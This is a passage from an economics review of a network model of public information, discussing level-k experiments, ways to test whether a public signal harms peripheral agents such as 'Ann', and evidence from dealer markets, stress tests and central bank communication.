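Ann gains from the signal up to level 8 and loses at level 9 and above. (These are levels 7 and 8 in the numbering that Shapiro and colleagues use.) With seven followers, the signal lowers the total payoff only at level 29 and above. Everyone gains at the levels typical of the experiments.

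The experiments could hardly have shown such large differences between levels, because their public and private signals were equally precise. With equal precision and r = 0.5, the level-2 weight on the public signal is only four percentage points below the equilibrium weight, compared with 42 points for Bob. Bob needs many steps of reasoning to approach equilibrium because each step adds only a little weight to a public signal that would get 5% based on precision alone.

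However, Bob can reach a harmful weight without thinking nine steps ahead. Ann loses whenever Bob and Carol each give the signal more than about 29% of the weight, no matter how they arrive at that weight and even if she responds to them as well as possible.

People might overestimate the public signal's precision. Cornand and Heinemann describe an experiment by Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015) in which the two signals were not equally precise. When participants estimated the state, they relied too heavily on the less precise signal. When that was the public signal, this mistake increased the weight they put on it, while limited reasoning reduced that weight. In one treatment the two effects cancelled out, and play could not be distinguished from equilibrium. Suppose Bob and Carol reason only at level 2 but believe the public signal deserves 17% of the weight instead of 5%. Each then puts 30%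 on it, which is enough to harm Ann.

Bob and Carol might also see that a shared number is easy to agree on. If both simply played the public signal, each would still gain 1.00 from it, not much less than the 1.24 they gain in equilibrium. Ann would lose 2.45, about six times her equilibrium loss. The Strasbourg players came closest to playing the public signal when only matching mattered. But in the experiment by Shapiro and colleagues, where r was 0.95, play stayed far from equilibrium, so a strong motive to match does not guarantee that people will play the public signal.

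A third possibility is that dealers who watch each other's quotes every day adjust to one another round by round, without any deep reasoning. Eight rounds would take them from level 1 to level 9. The Strasbourg players did not adjust this way at r = 0.25 or 0.5, but they had a new partner in almost every round and a much weaker motive to coordinate than Bob and Carol have.

### What would a test on a network look like?

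In these experiments, all players in a game had the same coordination motive, and each wanted to match either one partner or the average of a small group. Nobody was in Ann's position of wanting to match someone who cared only about matching somebody else. According to the theory, a public signal cannot lower anyone's expected payoff in such symmetric games when payoffs include losses from mismatch, as they did here. The results therefore bear on how people weight the signals, which is one part of Murayama's argument, but they do not test its main prediction.

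A direct test could put three people in the roles of Ann, Bob and Carol and compare Ann's earnings with and without a public signal. The public signal would have to be much less precise than the private ones. To match the running example, its error would need a standard deviation about 4.4 times that of a private error. With equally precise signals, as in Strasbourg, theory predicts that Ann gains whatever the motives are.

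Experimenters could also have a computer play Bob and Carol using the equilibrium rule. This would test whether Ann loses when others overreact, which follows almost directly from her payoff. It is harder to establish whether real people in those roles overreact enough to make her lose. Experimenters would need to test whether these players' weights exceed 29%, preferably among pairs who play together many times.

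### Do real markets have the harmful structure?

Murayama takes the contrast between over-the-counter markets and production networks from earlier studies, including Craig and von Peter (2014) and Li and Schürhoff (2019) on the dense cores of over-the-counter markets, and Atalay and colleagues (2011) on the loosely linked hubs of production networks. The theory predicts harm mainly in markets with a dense core.

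However, these studies describe business relationships, not coordination motives. In the running example, Bob and Carol must each have a motive of more than 0.87 towards the other before Ann can lose. Two dealers may trade with each other often and still lose far more from misjudging the value of a bond than from quoting different prices. If that is true of every dealer in the core, their out-degrees are all below one half and their centralities below two, so the public signal brings them closer to the state. Competing dealers may also want their quotes to differ, for instance to win customers from one another.

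Researchers also can't tell from trade records which dealer adapts to the other. If the dealers in each pair care equally about matching each other, a public signal can hurt individual dealers but cannot lower the total payoff. The total can fall only if many small dealers try to match core dealers who care much less about matching them. This is plausible because a small dealer may depend on one or two large ones, while a large dealer has many other partners. To establish it, researchers would need to see which dealers adjust their quotes in response to others' quotes, and separate those responses from reactions to the same news.

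One condition for a welfare loss probably holds in many markets. In the running example, the total payoff falls once there are slightly more than three peripheral agents for each core agent, and markets with a small core and many peripheral dealers easily exceed that ratio. The strength and direction of the motives therefore matter even more, and both are unknown.

Murayama reasonably concludes that regulators could gain a lot from collecting detailed network data, but more detailed trade records alone would not resolve either unknown. Quotes from before and after announcements would be more useful, because the theory predicts that core dealers react more strongly than peripheral dealers with the same private information.

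### What does the evidence on disclosure show?

Even in a core-periphery market, a public signal of this kind can lower the total payoff only if private signals are more than 4.24 times as precise. Dealers' private signals may well not be that much more precise than bank stress test results, because regulators see confidential records that dealers do not. Murayama cites Petrella and Resti (2013), Morgan and colleagues (2014) and Flannery and colleagues (2017) on stress tests, and describes the tests as a public signal that makes banks less opaque. Results that teach dealers a great deal are probably too precise to do harm through overreaction.

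A strong market reaction to an announcement does not prove that traders learn much from it. In the running example, the public signal reduces the variance of each person's estimation error by only 5%, yet Bob's action moves by half a unit for every unit of error in the signal. Someone who saw only Bob's reaction could wrongly conclude that the news was valuable. A better test would compare quotes before and after the announcement with what the asset later turned out to be worth.

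Murayama cites work by Coibion and colleagues (2018, 2020) showing that central bank forecasts shape firms' expectations, which then affect their prices. So firms use public information, but this doesn't show that they give it too much weight. As Svensson pointed out, central bank forecasts tend to be better than private ones. And if firms at the hubs of production networks have only weak motives to match one another, the theory predicts little of the overreaction that hurts Ann.

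Some field evidence suggests that publicity has effects of its own. According to Cornand and Heinemann, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2009) studied lenders with a common borrower and found that making information about the borrower public increased defaults, permanently reduced borrowing and left firms with fewer lenders. This fits the idea that people respond to what others will learn, since a lender who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw too. But lenders deciding whether to keep lending face a different problem from dealers choosing a price, and fewer loans are not always a loss to society, since some of the borrowers may have been bad risks.

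Evidence from central banking comes closer to Morris and Shin's concern about accuracy. Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2007) examined how markets responded to statements by members of the committee that sets US interest rates. According to Cornand and Heinemann, Ehrmann and Fratzscher argue that imprecise public information made the committee's later decisions harder to predict. This suggests that an imprecise announcement can mislead a market, but it does not show that traders were worse off overall, because they may have valued staying in line with one another. The evidence also does not separate core traders from peripheral ones, which a test of Murayama's theory would have to do.
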